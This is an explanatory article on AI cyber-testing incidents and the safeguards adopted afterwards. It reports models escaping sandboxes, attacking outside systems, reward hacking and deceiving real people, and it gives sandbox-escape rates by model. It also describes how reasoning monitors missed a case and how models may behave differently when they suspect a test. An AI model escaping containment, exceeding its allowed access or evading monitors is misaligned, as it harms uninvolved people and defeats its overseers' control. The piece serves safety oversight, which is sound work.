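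The environment does not seem to explain everything, because different models behaved differently in the same one. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. This comparison is rough because some agents influenced others. Anthropic found a similar difference when it recreated a misconfigured test in simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

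The environment also matters. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Assigning each cause a percentage of the blame makes little sense, because most of these incidents needed both a way out and a model that would use it. Fixing either could have prevented those incidents.

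The models' willingness may come partly from training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computer system meant to contain it, and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

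### New rules for testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each one.
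- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State what the model may and may not attack. Say "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access", which could make a real system look simulated.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

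Outside tests resumed under these rules, and Anthropic follows them too. AISI is also introducing monitoring during tests and now requires a reason for internet access instead of allowing it by default.

Monitoring can fail as well. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But monitors that checked the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Outsiders may also lack access to a model's reasoning, as AISI found when summaries were missing from its tests of Astra. Monitoring network traffic avoids both problems, and unusual traffic alerted AISI in July.

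Investigators are also getting more time and access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants researchers to trace misbehaviour to specific training, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees.

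### Are newer models safer to test?

Anthropic also measured how often its models escape a sandbox when they can. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
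| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 suspects unusually often that it is being tested, and it may behave worse when it doesn't. Even 3.1 per cent is more than 50 scenarios. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did, still needs isolation that works when a model tries to leave.

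### Who should run these tests?

Ending cyber tests would not make the models any less capable, and developers would have to choose safeguards without knowing what they needed to stop. Attackers with an open-weight model would keep experimenting. Outside tests can also reveal what a developer has missed. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and AISI's runs revealed a willingness to deceive real people.

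That doesn't justify testing on real people. Anthropic later reproduced much of the worrying behaviour in simulation, and AISI's Zero Energy range produced important results without internet access. Offline tests may understate what a model can do, but for most purposes that is acceptable because they protect people who never agreed to take part.

There is also a case for limiting who may run the riskiest tests, because every organisation that holds a model with its safeguards off has to contain it and protect it from theft. The same partner had built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Attackers also target testers. They stole a key to METR's account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information (METR, 2026). METR's initial scan of its own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

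Restricting tests to developers would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which began inside OpenAI, and it would remove the outsiders who check developers' claims. Limiting tests to governments would not have prevented AISI's incident. A better rule would require anyone who runs such a test, including the developer, to show that they can contain it. Anthropic's rules come close to this, but a company that decides who is secure enough to test its models could also use that power to exclude a critic. An independent body could apply the same standard without that conflict of interest.

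Safety requirements should depend on the test. Testing an agent that has tools, no safeguards and an instruction to break into a system needs a hardened sandbox and constant monitoring. These precautions may cost more than a university group can afford, but a group that only asks a safeguarded model written questions doesn't need them.
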